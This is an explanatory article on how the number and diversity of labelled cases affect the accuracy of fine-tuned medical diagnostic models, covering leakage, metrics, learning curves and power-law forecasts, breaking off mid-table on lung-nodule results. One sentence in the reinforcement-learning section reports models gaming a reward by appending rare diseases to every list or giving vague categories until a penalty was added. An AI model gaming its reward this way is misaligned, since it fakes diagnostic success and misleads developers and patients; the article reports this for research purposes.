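# How training-set size and case diversity affect the diagnostic accuracy of fine-tuned models

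## Fine-tuning a model to diagnose, and how its accuracy is measured

A diagnostic model is a computer program that takes a patient's scan, photograph or written record and outputs the disease it rates most probable. Most developers start with a base model, a neural network already trained on general data such as everyday photographs or internet text, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on patient cases with known diagnoses. A foundation model is a base model trained on very large, broad data and intended to be adapted to many tasks.

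How much fine-tuning improves a model's diagnoses depends on how many cases it is trained on and how much those cases differ from one another. Specialists have to provide the diagnoses for these cases, and *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) lists the high cost of that work among the field's persistent obstacles. Cases of rare diseases are also scarce regardless of budget. The 585 heart patients in *CardioLens* (2026), a collection of MRI studies from a Beijing hospital, included 13 with one rare type of heart-muscle disease and 2 with another.

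### One case through training

A labelled case is one patient record or image together with the diagnosis the model should learn to give, such as a single slice from a brain MRI scan labelled meningioma (a tumour of the membranes around the brain). In *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, Li and Oluwadare (2026) fine-tuned four image models on such slices to distinguish between meningioma, glioma and pituitary tumour. The models had already been trained on everyday photographs, so the researchers first replaced the last layer, which scored photographic categories, with a new layer that had one output for each of the three tumour types.

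The slice enters the network as a grid of numbers. Each layer combines those numbers using its weights, which are the values that training adjusts. The last layer outputs three probabilities. Suppose these are 0.2 for meningioma, 0.7 for glioma and 0.1 for pituitary tumour. The model then predicts glioma, which is wrong.

The training software then calculates the model's error, usually as cross-entropy, which for one case is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Here that is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. A probability of 1 would give an error of zero. The software then works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the error. It starts from the output scores, where the calculation is predicted probability minus target, which gives 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for meningioma, +0.7 for glioma and +0.1 for pituitary tumour. It then changes every weight slightly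 to raise the meningioma score and lower the other two. If the model then gave meningioma a probability of 0.25 on the same slice, the error would fall to 1.39.

Li and Oluwadare updated the model's weights after every 32 slices and went through the whole training set ten times. If the model already assigns a probability of 0.99 to the correct diagnosis, the error is only 0.01 and the weights barely change, so the thousandth typical glioma changes them less than the tenth does.

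Language models are trained on clinical text with the same loop. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, fine-tuned language models on hospital notes that averaged about 1,640 words. They deleted the current diagnosis from each note, added an instruction, and trained the models to produce a text with the diagnosis, an explanation and a label for whether the evidence was sufficient. They too used cross-entropy for the diagnosis, but a language model produces its answer in pieces, so the error depends on the probability it gives to each correct next piece of text.

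### Which weights change

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Linear probing, at the other extreme, freezes the encoder (the part of the network that turns an image or text into a list of numerical features) and trains only a new classifier on top of it.

Training only a new classifier can give much lower accuracy than fine-tuning the whole model. Phuntsho and colleagues compared the two methods at telling malignant from benign lung nodules, using 6,163 image patches. The new classifier had 131,329 trainable weights and reached an AUROC of 0.595, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Full fine-tuning changed 46.3 million weights and reached 0.900, but took about three times as long to train. These are validation scores from one dataset, but *Revisiting 2D Foundation Models for Scalable 3D Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports a similar gap for two other base models,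 0.654 against 0.899 and 0.702 against 0.919.

This order does not always hold. With few cases, full fine-tuning can overfit, meaning that the model learns quirks of the training cases and does worse on new patients. Phuntsho and colleagues also cite evidence that full fine-tuning can be less accurate than linear probing when the frozen features already suit the task.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is an intermediate approach. The developer freezes the original weights and adds pairs of small trainable matrices beside some of the large ones, typically in the attention layers, as *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes for pathology images. A weight matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds about 67 million numbers. LoRA at rank 8 limits the change in this matrix to the product of an 8,192-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-8,192 matrix, which together hold 131,072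 numbers, or about 0.2% as many. Zhou and colleagues used rank 8 to fine-tune models with 70 billion weights.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on a score for its answer instead of a target text. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hua, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 959 pathology cases with known diagnoses. The model wrote out its reasoning and an ordered list of candidate diseases, and a larger language model checked the list against the known answer. The reward depends on where the right diagnosis ranks. For a list of three, with the setting the researchers chose for first consultations, the reward is 0.73 if the right diagnosis is first, 0.21 if it is second, 0.06 if it is third, and zero if it is missing. Training then makes answers with high rewards more probable. Each case needs only a confirmed diagnosis, not an example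 answer to imitate, but the reward has to be hard to cheat. Hua and colleagues had to add a penalty because models would append rare diseases to every list or offer categories so vague that they matched many diseases.

The number of cases needed to train a new classifier on a good frozen encoder may not be enough for full fine-tuning. The classifier's accuracy may also stop improving at a level that full fine-tuning would exceed.

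### Training, validation and test sets

A model's score on its training cases is a poor guide to its accuracy on new patients, so developers divide their cases into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's weights and the validation set to choose between versions of the model, for example to decide when to stop training. They use the test set only for the final score. Zhou and colleagues randomly divided 24,367 notes in the ratio 7:1:2, with 17,057 for training, 2,436 for validation and 4,874 for testing. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, calls the validation set "tuning data" in its glossary of AI terms, because "validation" has a separate legal meaning in device regulation.

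Training and test data should be split by patient, so that no patient's slices appear in both. Li and Oluwadare's 3,064 slices came from only 233 patients, and neighbouring slices of one head share anatomy, tumour shape and scanner settings. Li and Oluwadare trained each of their four models under two schemes with equal numbers of slices and equal tumour counts. One scheme kept each patient's slices together, and the other assigned slices at random. Random assignment raised balanced accuracy (the share of slices correctly identified, averaged over the three tumour types) by 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points. ResNet50's score, for example, rose from 93.9% to 98.2%. None of the slices were exact duplicates, so removing copies would not have prevented the increase.

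Other data have shown far larger effects. Yağış and colleagues, in work cited by *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026), found that randomly dividing brain MRI slices between training and test sets inflated test accuracy for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease by 29% to 55% across four datasets. Eye photographs carry the same risk when a patient's left eye is in the training set and the right eye is in the test set. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) traces 201 test images in a popular public brain-tumour collection to their patients and finds that 192 had another slice from the same patient in the training set.

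Such leakage is a particular problem for studies of dataset size because it can inflate accuracy more as the training set grows. As more slices are added, more test patients are likely to have another of their slices in the training set, so the score can keep rising even if the model gets no better at diagnosing new patients.

A test is internal if its cases come from the same hospital as the training cases, even when no patient appears in both sets. An external test set comes from a hospital or study that supplied no training cases, and it can expose a model that relies on the marks of one scanner or the habits of one clinic. In draft guidance issued in January 2025, the FDA advises that test data should generally come from sites other than those used in development. Zhou and colleagues ran both kinds of test. They trained models on notes from a Boston hospital, then tested them on other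 notes from that hospital and on 908 notes from Minnesota. They also left six diseases out of the training data to see how the models handled conditions they had not been trained on.

### Accuracy, and what it can hide

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model diagnoses correctly. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated for one disease at a time. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of patients with the disease whom the model correctly identifies as having it. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the model correctly identifies as not having it.

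If 90 of 100 patients have a common disease and the other 10 have a rare one, a model that always diagnoses the common disease has an accuracy of 90%, but its sensitivity for the rare disease is zero.

Macro-F1 shows this failure because it weights each disease equally, however few patients have it. For each disease, F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of the model's positive calls that are correct. It equals twice the correct calls, divided by the sum of twice the correct calls, the false alarms and the misses. The common disease has 90 correct calls, 10 false alarms (the rare-disease patients) and no misses, so its F1 is 180/190, or 0.95. The rare disease has no correct calls and 10 misses, so its F1 is 0. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.47.

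A second model might find 6 of the 10 rare cases but wrongly give the rare diagnosis to 9 patients with the common disease.

| Measure | Never names the rare disease | Finds 6 of 10, with 9 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 87% |
| Sensitivity, rare disease | 0% | 60% |
| Specificity, rare disease | 100% | 90% |
| F1, common disease | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| F1, rare disease | 0 | 0.48 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

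The second model is slightly less accurate, but most clinicians would prefer it. Macro-F1 also has a weakness, because it depends heavily on a few patients. Finding one more rare case would raise the second model's score from 0.70 to 0.73.

Real models show the pattern in the first column. In *CardioLens*, Gemma-4-31B, a general-purpose model not fine-tuned for the task, scored 50.8% for diagnostic accuracy but only 27.7% for F1. It assigned 53% of normal hearts to the most common disease category in the collection and misclassified both patients with the rarest subtype.

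AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks cases, not whether its final diagnoses are correct. It is the chance that the model scores a random case with the disease above a random case without it. With 10 rare cases and 90 others there are 900 such pairs, and if the rare case scores higher in 810 of them, AUROC for that disease is 0.90. A model can have a high AUROC and still never diagnose the disease. If it gave every rare case a 0.3 probability of having the rare disease and every other case 0.1, its AUROC would be 1, yet it would diagnose the common disease every time. In that situation the developer needs a lower threshold for the rare diagnosis, and collecting more training cases would take more work to get the same result.

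### What counts as a case

Dataset sizes are published in several different units. *CardioLens* contains 585 patients, 5,969 image files, 473,896 slices and 13,494 question-and-answer pairs, and any of these could be reported as its size. When measuring how accuracy grows with training-set size, the size is the number of distinct labelled cases, excluding copies and rewordings.

A thousand images of 100 patients provide only 100 examples of how a disease varies between people, because ten slices of one tumour show the same disease in the same body, usually on the same machine. Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem in testing. If each patient supplies ten images and the results within a patient correlate at 0.5, a score from 1,000 images is about as precise as one from 1,000/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or 182, independent images. The formula does not apply exactly to training, where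 the value of a second slice depends on how different it looks, but it gives a rough idea of how much less information repeated images add. When a study reports only the number of images, it is safest to assume that there were fewer cases.

Text datasets can also contain more examples than patients. Zhou and colleagues made the incomplete notes in their dataset by masking part of the evidence, and a masked note adds no new patient if its original is also in the set. In one experiment they kept as little as 10% of their training notes and duplicated them until the set was back to full size, which left a tenth as many distinct cases in the same number of files. Generated dialogues can also inflate the count. Only 287 of Hua and colleagues' 959 training cases contained real test results, and a simulator supplied answers when the model asked for other examinations. Such dialogues may be useful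 for training, but ten of them built on one patient should still be counted as one patient.

The number of training cases does not measure their diversity or coverage. Case diversity is how much the training cases differ in disease, presentation, patient, hospital and equipment. Coverage is the share of future cases whose disease pattern is represented in the training set. If the 100 patients above are typical of a clinic, a training set without the rare disease covers at most 90% of that clinic's future cases, whether it contains 500 cases or 50,000.

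### Learning curves and plateaus

A learning curve plots accuracy on a fixed test set against training-set size. To draw one, a developer fine-tunes separate copies of the same base model on, for example, 100, 200 and 400 cases, and scores each copy on that test set. AUROC or macro-F1 can be plotted instead of accuracy. Most curves rise steeply at first and then flatten, often roughly following a power law.

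A plateau is the part of the curve where more cases bring no gain that matters or can be measured. Whether a gain matters is a clinical judgement, but a small test set can hide one that does. With 100 test patients and an accuracy near 90%, chance moves the score by about 3 points either way, so a real gain of 2 points can easily look like a flat line. The choice of measure can also produce a plateau. If a developer moved from the first model in the table to the second by adding rare cases, accuracy would slip from 90% to 87% while macro-F1 rose by half. A developer who tracked only accuracy might then stop collecting cases.

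## Measuring and forecasting accuracy at different training-set sizes

A learning curve is built from many separate training runs, and the way a developer sets up those runs can distort it. If models given small subsets are trained too little, or if models at each training-set size are tested on different patients, the curve can rise or flatten for reasons unrelated to the number of cases.

### Scores to collect before fine-tuning

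The learning curve should start at zero cases, with the score of the unmodified base model. Without that point, a developer can mistake recovery from an initial loss of accuracy for improvement over the base model. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (Gao, Hart and Sullivan, 2026) reports fine-tuning a model that already measured fetal heads on hospital ultrasound scans so that it would work on images from a $1,350 handheld probe. From 4 images up to 27, each doubling of the training set cut the average error by 0.75 mm, which looks like steady progress. But training on two images had made the model significantly worse than the base model, and no larger set clearly beat the base model. The best result, with 16 images, was an improvement of 1.37 mm, with a 95% interval from −0.51 to 3.25 mm.

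Some models, such as image classifiers with a new last layer, have no meaningful score with zero training cases because that layer starts with random weights. Their learning curves have to begin at the smallest training subset.

A second reference is the accuracy of a current general-purpose model given the same test cases and written instructions but no fine-tuning. If that model already reaches the accuracy the clinic needs, the dataset may not be worth building. General models improve within months, so this test needs repeating during a long project.

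A simple model trained on the same labels is also worth including, because it shows how much fine-tuning adds. In *Train After You Measure*, Lucca (2026) made this comparison with emails instead of patients, and wrote down the predictions and the rules for judging them before the study's first fine-tuning run. With 587 labelled emails, a fine-tuned model with 4 billion weights identified the type of 76.7% of test emails, while logistic regression on word and letter patterns reached 73.3%. The fine-tuned model took 1.7 seconds per email and logistic regression took under a millisecond. The fine-tuned model was better at rare types, with a macro-F1 of 0.58 against 0.41, so the extra time might still be justified.

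### A fixed test set, large enough to show the gain

Models trained on different numbers of patients should be tested on the same patients. *Prompting is not enough* (2026) trained models to rate how doctors and families share decisions during children's appointments, and measured agreement with human raters by kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Average kappa was 0.11 with 6 patients, 0.20 with 9, 0.18 with 12 and 0.23 with all 19. But the smaller experiments had fewer patients for evaluation as well as for training. The paper concluded that more data might help, but that the results could not establish the shape of the learning curve or rule out a plateau.

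The size of the test set limits how small a gain the curve can show. If a model gets a share p of n test cases right, the 95% interval around its accuracy is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 500 test cases and 80% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is 3.5 percentage points either way. Narrowing it to 1 point either way takes about 6,150 cases. Lucca had 135 test emails, which gave an interval about 15 points wide in total. With 100 or more labels, every difference in accuracy between the fine-tuned and simple models fell within that interval.

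Comparing two training-set sizes on the same patients is more precise than that formula suggests, because an unusually hard test set lowers both scores. Suppose the model trained on 800 cases correctly diagnoses 30 test patients whom the 400-case model got wrong, but misses 20 whom the 400-case model got right. With 500 test patients, the net gain is 2 percentage points, with an interval of about 2.8 points either way. With two separate test sets of 500, the interval would have been almost 5 points either way. Doubling the training set may have helped, but this test can't confirm it because the interval includes zero.

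AUROC estimates are often noisier than accuracy estimates because their precision depends on how many test patients have the disease. For a test set of 500 patients, 50 of them diseased, and an AUROC of 0.90, a standard approximation gives a confidence interval of about ±0.06. Detecting a rise from 0.90 to 0.92 requires many more diseased patients in the test set, and these are usually the scarcest.

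### Nested subsets and repeated draws

A convenient set of sizes is 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 cases. The subsets should be nested, meaning that the 100-case subset contains all the cases in the 50-case subset plus 50 more. Each step then adds cases without replacing any, which removes one source of chance from the comparison. *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (Harvey, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used nested subsets of 60, 94, 147, 230 and 360 medical images for the same purpose.

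The developer should sample whole patients rather than single images, and keep the mix of diseases the same at every training-set size. If the mix varies, the 400-case model might do better only because its subset included more of a difficult disease. Subsets with the same number of patients can still contain very different amounts of data. In *Prompting is not enough*, subsets of six patients contained anywhere from 909 to 3,358 segments of recorded conversation.

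One series of nested subsets can also give unusually high accuracy by chance, so the developer should reshuffle the patients and rebuild the whole series, perhaps five times. Accuracy varies most at small sizes, which benefit from extra draws. At large sizes, the spread between draws is misleadingly narrow because the draws overlap. If 1,600 cases are available, two random draws of 800 share about 400 cases, and every draw of 1,600 is the same set. In the study by Gao and colleagues, all five draws of 27 images used the entire pool, so the remaining spread came only from randomness in training.

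### Equal epochs or equal steps

An epoch is one pass through the training set, and a step is one update of the weights. If a developer trains for 10 epochs and updates the weights after every 20 cases, a subset of 100 cases gets 50 steps and a set of 1,600 gets 800. Because the smaller subset also gets a sixteenth as many steps, the curve of accuracy against training-set size exaggerates the benefit of collecting more cases.

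Using the same number of steps at every size removes that imbalance, but the model then sees each case more often when the training set is smaller. At 800 steps, the 100-case model sees each case 160 times and may overfit. Gao and colleagues used 600 steps at every size, so the model trained on their smallest set, which had two images, went through it 600 times. They had also chosen the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, using all 27 images. The harm from training on two images may therefore be partly due to the number of steps and the learning rate.

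Using the same number of training steps for every set size can also put larger sets at a disadvantage. *Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (2026), which trained a tiny language model on news text, found that gains from larger subsets soon stopped because the number of steps was fixed. In *JetParticle-JEPA* (2026), a study of particle-physics data, the best number of fine-tuning steps increased with training-set size.

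Two studies of language models seem to disagree about whether repeating examples can replace adding new ones. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models on long written solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. With 51,200 training steps in each case, 32 passes through 1,600 examples gave an average accuracy of 39% on three difficult tests, while one pass through 51,200 examples gave 17%. A learning curve from this experiment, with the number of steps held fixed, would therefore show accuracy falling as the training set grew. Part of the reason is that models trained for one pass finished only 24% of their answers, compared with 89% after 32 passes.

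In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) found that training on new examples worked better than repeating old ones. On several business tasks, they compared repeated passes through 5,000 examples with fewer passes through 10,000, keeping the total number of examples processed the same. Cross-entropy on the validation set was lower with 10,000 examples in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average, and the best number of epochs stayed near two.

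The choice of measure explains some of the conflict. In O'Neill and colleagues' runs, cross-entropy worsened after about two epochs, while the judged quality of the outputs held steady or rose for up to eight epochs. Kopiczko and colleagues also saw accuracy improve while validation error rose. A developer who stops training when cross-entropy is lowest might therefore stop before the model gives its best diagnoses. Neither study used patient cases, so developers of medical models have to check this themselves.

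The fairest design chooses a separate stopping point for each training-set size, using the validation set and the same measure that the curve will show. Harvey and colleagues tuned the number of epochs and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) separately at every size. If limited computing power requires the same number of steps at every size, the learning rate can still vary. In *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025), every run processed 1,024 batches, but each subset size had its own learning rate. Whatever the design, each size should get the same number of tuning attempts.

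Validation cases also need labels, so a model trained on 50 cases and tuned on 1,000 validation cases requires 1,050 labels. A team with only 50 labeled cases could not reproduce its score.

### Plotting the curve and fitting a power law

The developer should plot accuracy against training-set size on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling of the training set takes up the same width. If accuracy rises by 2 points with every doubling from 50 cases to 1,600, the curve is a straight line on this axis. On an ordinary axis, the last doubling fills half the plot and the curve seems to level off. Gains per 100 cases can mislead in the same way. Lucca counted a curve as saturated when it gained less than 1 point per 100 labels. By that rule, a model that gains 2 points between 1,600 and 3,200 cases has saturated, because it gains only 0.125 points per 100.

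Clinical researchers also use learning curves to plan how much data to collect, as Zaloumis, Rajasekhar and Simpson (2025), in *How to use learning curves to evaluate the sample size*, describe for malaria prediction models. To forecast accuracy beyond the largest subset, the developer fits a formula to the measured points. The usual choice is a power law:

AUROC(n) = a − b/n^c

Here n is the number of training cases and a is the limit that AUROC approaches as n grows. The number b sets how far below the limit the curve starts, and c sets how fast the gap shrinks. The expected gain from one more case is the slope of the curve, bc/n^(c+1).

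If AUROC after training on n cases is a − b/nᶜ, with a = 0.95, b = 0.5 and c = 0.5, the gap to the limit of 0.95 at 100 cases is 0.5/√100, or 0.05, so AUROC is 0.90. At 400 cases it is 0.925, and at 1,600 it is 0.9375. Each fourfold increase halves the gap, so the first 300 extra cases add 0.025 to AUROC and the next 1,200 add 0.0125. The slope falls from 0.00025 per case at 100 cases to about 0.000004 at 1,600.

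Rearranging the formula gives the number of cases needed for a target T:

n = (b/(a − T))^(1/c)

Reaching a target of 0.94 takes 2,500 cases, and reaching 0.945 takes 10,000. No number of cases is enough to reach 0.95. Targets near the limit therefore require far more cases, and a small error in the estimated limit can make the calculated number of cases useless.

That error is hard to avoid with a small pilot. The table compares the curve above with another power law with a limit of 1.00 (b = 0.385 and c = 0.292).

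| Training cases | AUROC, limit 0.95 | AUROC, limit 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| 50 | 0.879 | 0.877 |
| 100 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 400 | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| 1,600 | 0.938 | 0.956 |

Up to 100 training cases, the two curves differ by at most about 0.002, too little for an ordinary test set to detect. Yet one reaches 0.95 at about 1,070 cases and the other never does. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work that puts the safe minimum for fitting such curves at about five training-set sizes. A wide range of sizes also helps, because the curves separate only at large sizes.

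Harvey and colleagues kept an image model's encoder frozen, trained a new classifier on up to 360 X-rays, ultrasound images or CT scans, and then used the scores to predict AUROC for larger training sets. When the larger set had up to twice as many cases, the typical error of an ordinary power law ranged from 0.1 to 2.2 AUROC points (a point is 0.01) across 15 tasks. When it had between 2 and about 50 times as many, the typical error ranged from 0.4 to 4.0 points across nine tasks. An arctangent curve fitted to the same scores did about as well up to twice the size, but beyond that it missed by 15 points on one task, detecting infiltrates on chest X-rays.

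Another method forecasts a range instead of a single curve. At 20,000 training cases, its 95% intervals contained every repeated result for six of seven tasks, so they were wider than necessary. For the seventh task, detecting fluid around the lungs, the intervals contained only 49% of the repeated results. A forecast for twice the pilot size is usually good enough to plan the next round of labelling, but one for 50 times the pilot size is closer to a rough guess.

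### Forecasts from 50 positive chest X-rays

Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025) reported in *How Many Samples to Label for an Application Given a Foundation Model?* that learning curves from just 50 labelled cases accurately forecast a model's final plateau.

In one study, researchers took chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection, and used labels that software had extracted from the radiologists' reports. For each of 21 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a rib fracture, they built a separate yes-or-no task with five normal X-rays for every abnormal one. They compared four encoders. ResNet-50 had been trained on everyday photographs, RadDINO-Maira2 on 1.2 million medical images without text, and XrayCLIP and XraySigLIP on a million medical images paired with text.

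The researchers froze each encoder and trained only a new classifier on top. Training sets contained 5 to 50 positive cases in steps of 5, then 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 where enough existed. They ran each combination ten times with different random draws and fitted the power law above. They then used only the runs with 50 or fewer positives to forecast how many the model would need to reach an AUROC of 0.90.

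These numbers count only the abnormal X-rays. A forecast of 67 means 67 abnormal and 335 normal X-rays, or 402 labelled images. Even the smallest runs also needed labels for the validation set, which was used to decide when to stop training and stayed fixed at a tenth of all the data for that finding.

The forecasts do carry useful information. XraySigLIP has results for 20 findings, and for 16 of them the forecast was below 300 positives. In 12 of those 16, AUROC did reach 0.90 when the researchers trained on all available data. The other four forecasts were above 1,000, and none of those models reached 0.90. But a quarter of the optimistic forecasts look wrong:

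| Finding | Positives forecast for AUROC 0.90 | AUROC with all available data |
|---|---|---|
| Lung atelectasis (partial collapse) | 67 | 0.81 |
| Rib fractures | 92 | 0.87 |
| Calcified aorta | 97 | 0.89 |
| Dilated oesophagus | 161 | 0.82 |

The paper does not give the number of available cases for each finding, so some of these models may have had fewer positives than the forecast required. That is plausible for a dilated oesophagus but much less likely for atelectasis, one of the most common findings on chest X-rays. The model for calcified aorta missed by only 0.01, which could easily be chance.

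A team that chose its encoder from the pilot curves for atelectasis would have picked the worse one. XrayCLIP was forecast to need 7,071 positives, about a hundred times as many as XraySigLIP, but it finished with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for XraySigLIP.

The fitting method also has a weakness, because Nechaev and colleagues required the limit a to lie between 0.8 and 1.0. Even if a model can never do better than 0.7, its fitted curve must climb towards 0.8 or higher. This matters for the weaker encoders, such as ResNet-50, whose score of 0.45 for a dilated oesophagus is worse than guessing. The lower bound can't explain the atelectasis forecast, though, because a curve that reaches 0.90 must have a limit above 0.90 anyway. That forecast was too high because of the early points it was fitted to.

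The bounds also make plateau forecasts look better than they may be. XraySigLIP's final scores ran from 0.73 to 1.00, and guessing 0.90 for every finding would have been off by only 0.055 on average. A forecasting method should beat that guess. The researchers also report a strong correlation between a curve's early slope and its final AUROC, but even a strong correlation across 21 findings and four encoders can leave the forecast for any one finding badly off.

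Harvey and colleagues set the bounds more carefully. Their lower bound for the limit is the best score already seen in the pilot, and their upper bound comes from people who know the task. For head CT scans they used an upper bound of 0.95, because noisy images and disagreement between doctors can make a perfect classifier impossible even with unlimited data. Whatever the bounds, a fitted limit exactly equal to one of them suggests that the data have not determined the limit.

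### Predicting the curve from 32 examples

All these forecasts require a developer to first train models on training sets of several sizes. In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) tried to predict the curve without any fine-tuning on the new task.

They first measured how accuracy actually changed with training-set size on 30 text tasks, including law, customer messages, logic puzzles and two medical tasks. They fine-tuned all 8 billion weights of the language model Llama 3.1 8B on 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 examples. Average accuracy was 49% before fine-tuning, which raised it by an average of 15.5 points with 50 examples, 36 with 1,000, 40 with 2,500 and 41.2 with 5,000. (The paper labels these figures raw accuracy, but they match the gain over the unmodified model.) On most tasks, accuracy had nearly levelled off by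 2,500 to 5,000 examples.

No run lasted more than 500 steps of 32 examples, which allows about 320 passes through 50 examples but only three through 5,000. This limit may have flattened some curves at the largest training-set sizes. When Je and Raffel repeated the experiment with new random draws, accuracy on a typical task varied by about 3 points at 50 examples but only about 1 point at 5,000.

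Their prediction method rests on whether examples pull the model's weights in the same direction. If learning one example also improves the answers to others, a few examples should be enough. If each one pulls a different way, the model needs more of them. The method has five steps:

1. Run the base model on up to 2,500 unlabelled examples and find the 10% where it gives the lowest probability to its own answers.
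2. Draw 32 of these low-confidence examples at random and label them.
3. Calculate the gradient for each one, which is the list of weight changes that would most quickly reduce the error on it. To save memory, Je and Raffel did this for a LoRA add-on instead of the full model.
4. Compare the gradients in all 496 possible pairs using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Take the median.
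5. Convert the median into a predicted learning curve, using a relationship fitted to other tasks.

Je and Raffel rescaled each learning curve so that 0 is the unmodified model's accuracy and 1 is the best attainable, usually human accuracy. They also rescaled the logarithm of the number of examples so that 5,000 examples is 1. The area A under the rescaled curve is near 1 if the model learns quickly and near 0 if it learns slowly. (This area is unrelated to AUROC.) For Llama 3.1 8B, they found that A is about 0.310 + 0.545 × the median similarity. Reaching a share y of the possible gain then requires about 5,000^x examples, where x = y^(A/(1 − A)).

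When the median similarity is 0.21, the average across the tasks, A is 0.42, and the formula predicts 70% of the possible gain at about 700 examples and 90% at about 2,600. When the similarity is 0.5, A is 0.58, and the formula predicts the same gains at about 180 and 1,560 examples.

Across the 30 tasks, the predicted area was off by 0.086 on average, which the paper reports as an 8.6% error. The resulting error in the number of examples can be much larger. If the true area in the first example were 0.086 higher or lower, reaching 70% of the gain would take about 350 or 1,200 examples, respectively, instead of 700. Always guessing the average area, 0.42, would have given an average error of about 0.12, so predicting from the gradients reduces the error by roughly a third.

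Je and Raffel also calculated that a team using the method to reach 90% of human-level performance would label 701 more examples than necessary on average and carry out one extra training run. Labelling all 5,000 examples at the start would waste 2,602. Labelling in stages and retraining each time would waste none but take five extra runs. Labelling in stages seems better for most diagnostic projects, where a specialist's time costs more than a few hours of computing.

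The method's values of 0.310 and 0.545 apply only to that model, so a developer with a different one would have to fit new values on many tasks with known curves. The method also assumes that fine-tuning on 5,000 examples will bring the model close to human accuracy. This was not true for MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, where accuracy was still well short of human level with 10,000 examples. The other medical task, spotting reports of drug side effects, was among the fastest to learn, rising from 47% to 95%. Broad diagnosis is probably closer to exam questions covering 21 medical subjects than to a yes-or-no question about side effects.

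### Late jumps and falling curves

Accuracy can barely improve with small training sets and then rise sharply once the set passes a certain size, as it did on some of Je and Raffel's tasks. A power law with positive b and c cannot describe this shape, because it always rises and each extra case adds less than the one before. A pilot that ended before the jump would have shown a plateau, and no formula fitted to those points could have predicted the later rise.

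Other curves fall at larger training-set sizes. Lucca's smaller model, with 0.8 billion weights, correctly identified the type of 49% of emails after training on 50 labels, 78.5% after 400, and 74% after 587. The drop is six emails out of 135, so it may be due to chance. Je and Raffel's curves can't fall because they replaced any lower score with the best score from a smaller set. That makes sense for a developer who can use the smaller set, but it hides drops that may indicate a problem with the added cases.

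*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured how common these shapes are in learning curves for 28 methods, including simple baselines, on 265 datasets, most of them small tables of numbers and categories. About 14% of the curves broke the expected pattern by a statistically significant amount. Some got worse and then recovered, some got worse for good, and some improved suddenly. The share was under 2% for decision trees but 28% for a basic neural network. Standard formulas fitted the irregular curves much worse. The study did not include fine-tuned models, so the percentages may not apply to them, but they are a good reason to measure accuracy at more than three or four training-set sizes.

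Before relying on a forecast, a developer can test it by fitting the curve to all but the largest training-set size and predicting the score at that size. If scores at sizes up to 400 cases fail to predict the score at 800, the developer should not trust them to predict the score at 6,400. The test can't rule out a jump in accuracy at larger sizes, but it needs no new labels, and the developer can repeat it each time a new batch of cases arrives.

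A flat stretch in the learning curve needs a similar check, because testing only one larger size can't show whether improvement has paused or reached a plateau. *Automatic sequence identification in multicentric prostate multiparametric MRI datasets for clinical machine-learning* describes a check that uses eight training-set sizes, from 1% to 100% of the data, and a single held-out test set. The researchers first looked for a point where the rate of improvement changed, then checked that performance stayed stable at every larger size.

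## How many labelled images diagnostic models have needed

Published learning curves for image diagnosis flatten at very different training-set sizes. One model for lung nodules performed nearly as well as clinicians with roughly 3,000 labelled nodules, while models for detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays were still improving at 291,000 images. A developer setting a target for a new dataset therefore needs the study closest to the planned task. The developer also needs to know what that study's model had already learned, how many of the study's cases were distinct, and which patients the researchers tested the model on.

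### Lung nodules on screening CT

A lung nodule is a small spot on a chest CT scan. Most are harmless, but a few are early cancers, so screening programmes have to decide which patients need follow-up. Obreja and colleagues (2026), at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, trained a model on different shares of 16,077 nodules from a US screening trial and measured how well it estimated cancer risk. Their external test set came from a Danish trial. According to the Radiological Society of North America's news report *Model Predicts Lung Nodule Risk with Fewer Data*, training on 80% of the nodules worked as well as training on all of them. With 20%, the model did nearly as well as 11 clinicians.

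One analysis of nodules from these two trials reports the scores for such a curve. The researchers set aside a fifth of the US nodules for validation and trained models on random subsets of the remaining 12,900 or so. They tested each model on 59 malignant nodules and 118 benign ones of similar size.

| Share of training set | Nodules | Malignant nodules | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
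| 10% | about 1,290 | about 100 | 0.74 (0.67–0.82) |
| 20% | about 2,570 | about 200 | 0.79 (0.72–0.85) |
| 30% | about 3,860 | about 300 | 0.81 (0.74–0.87) |
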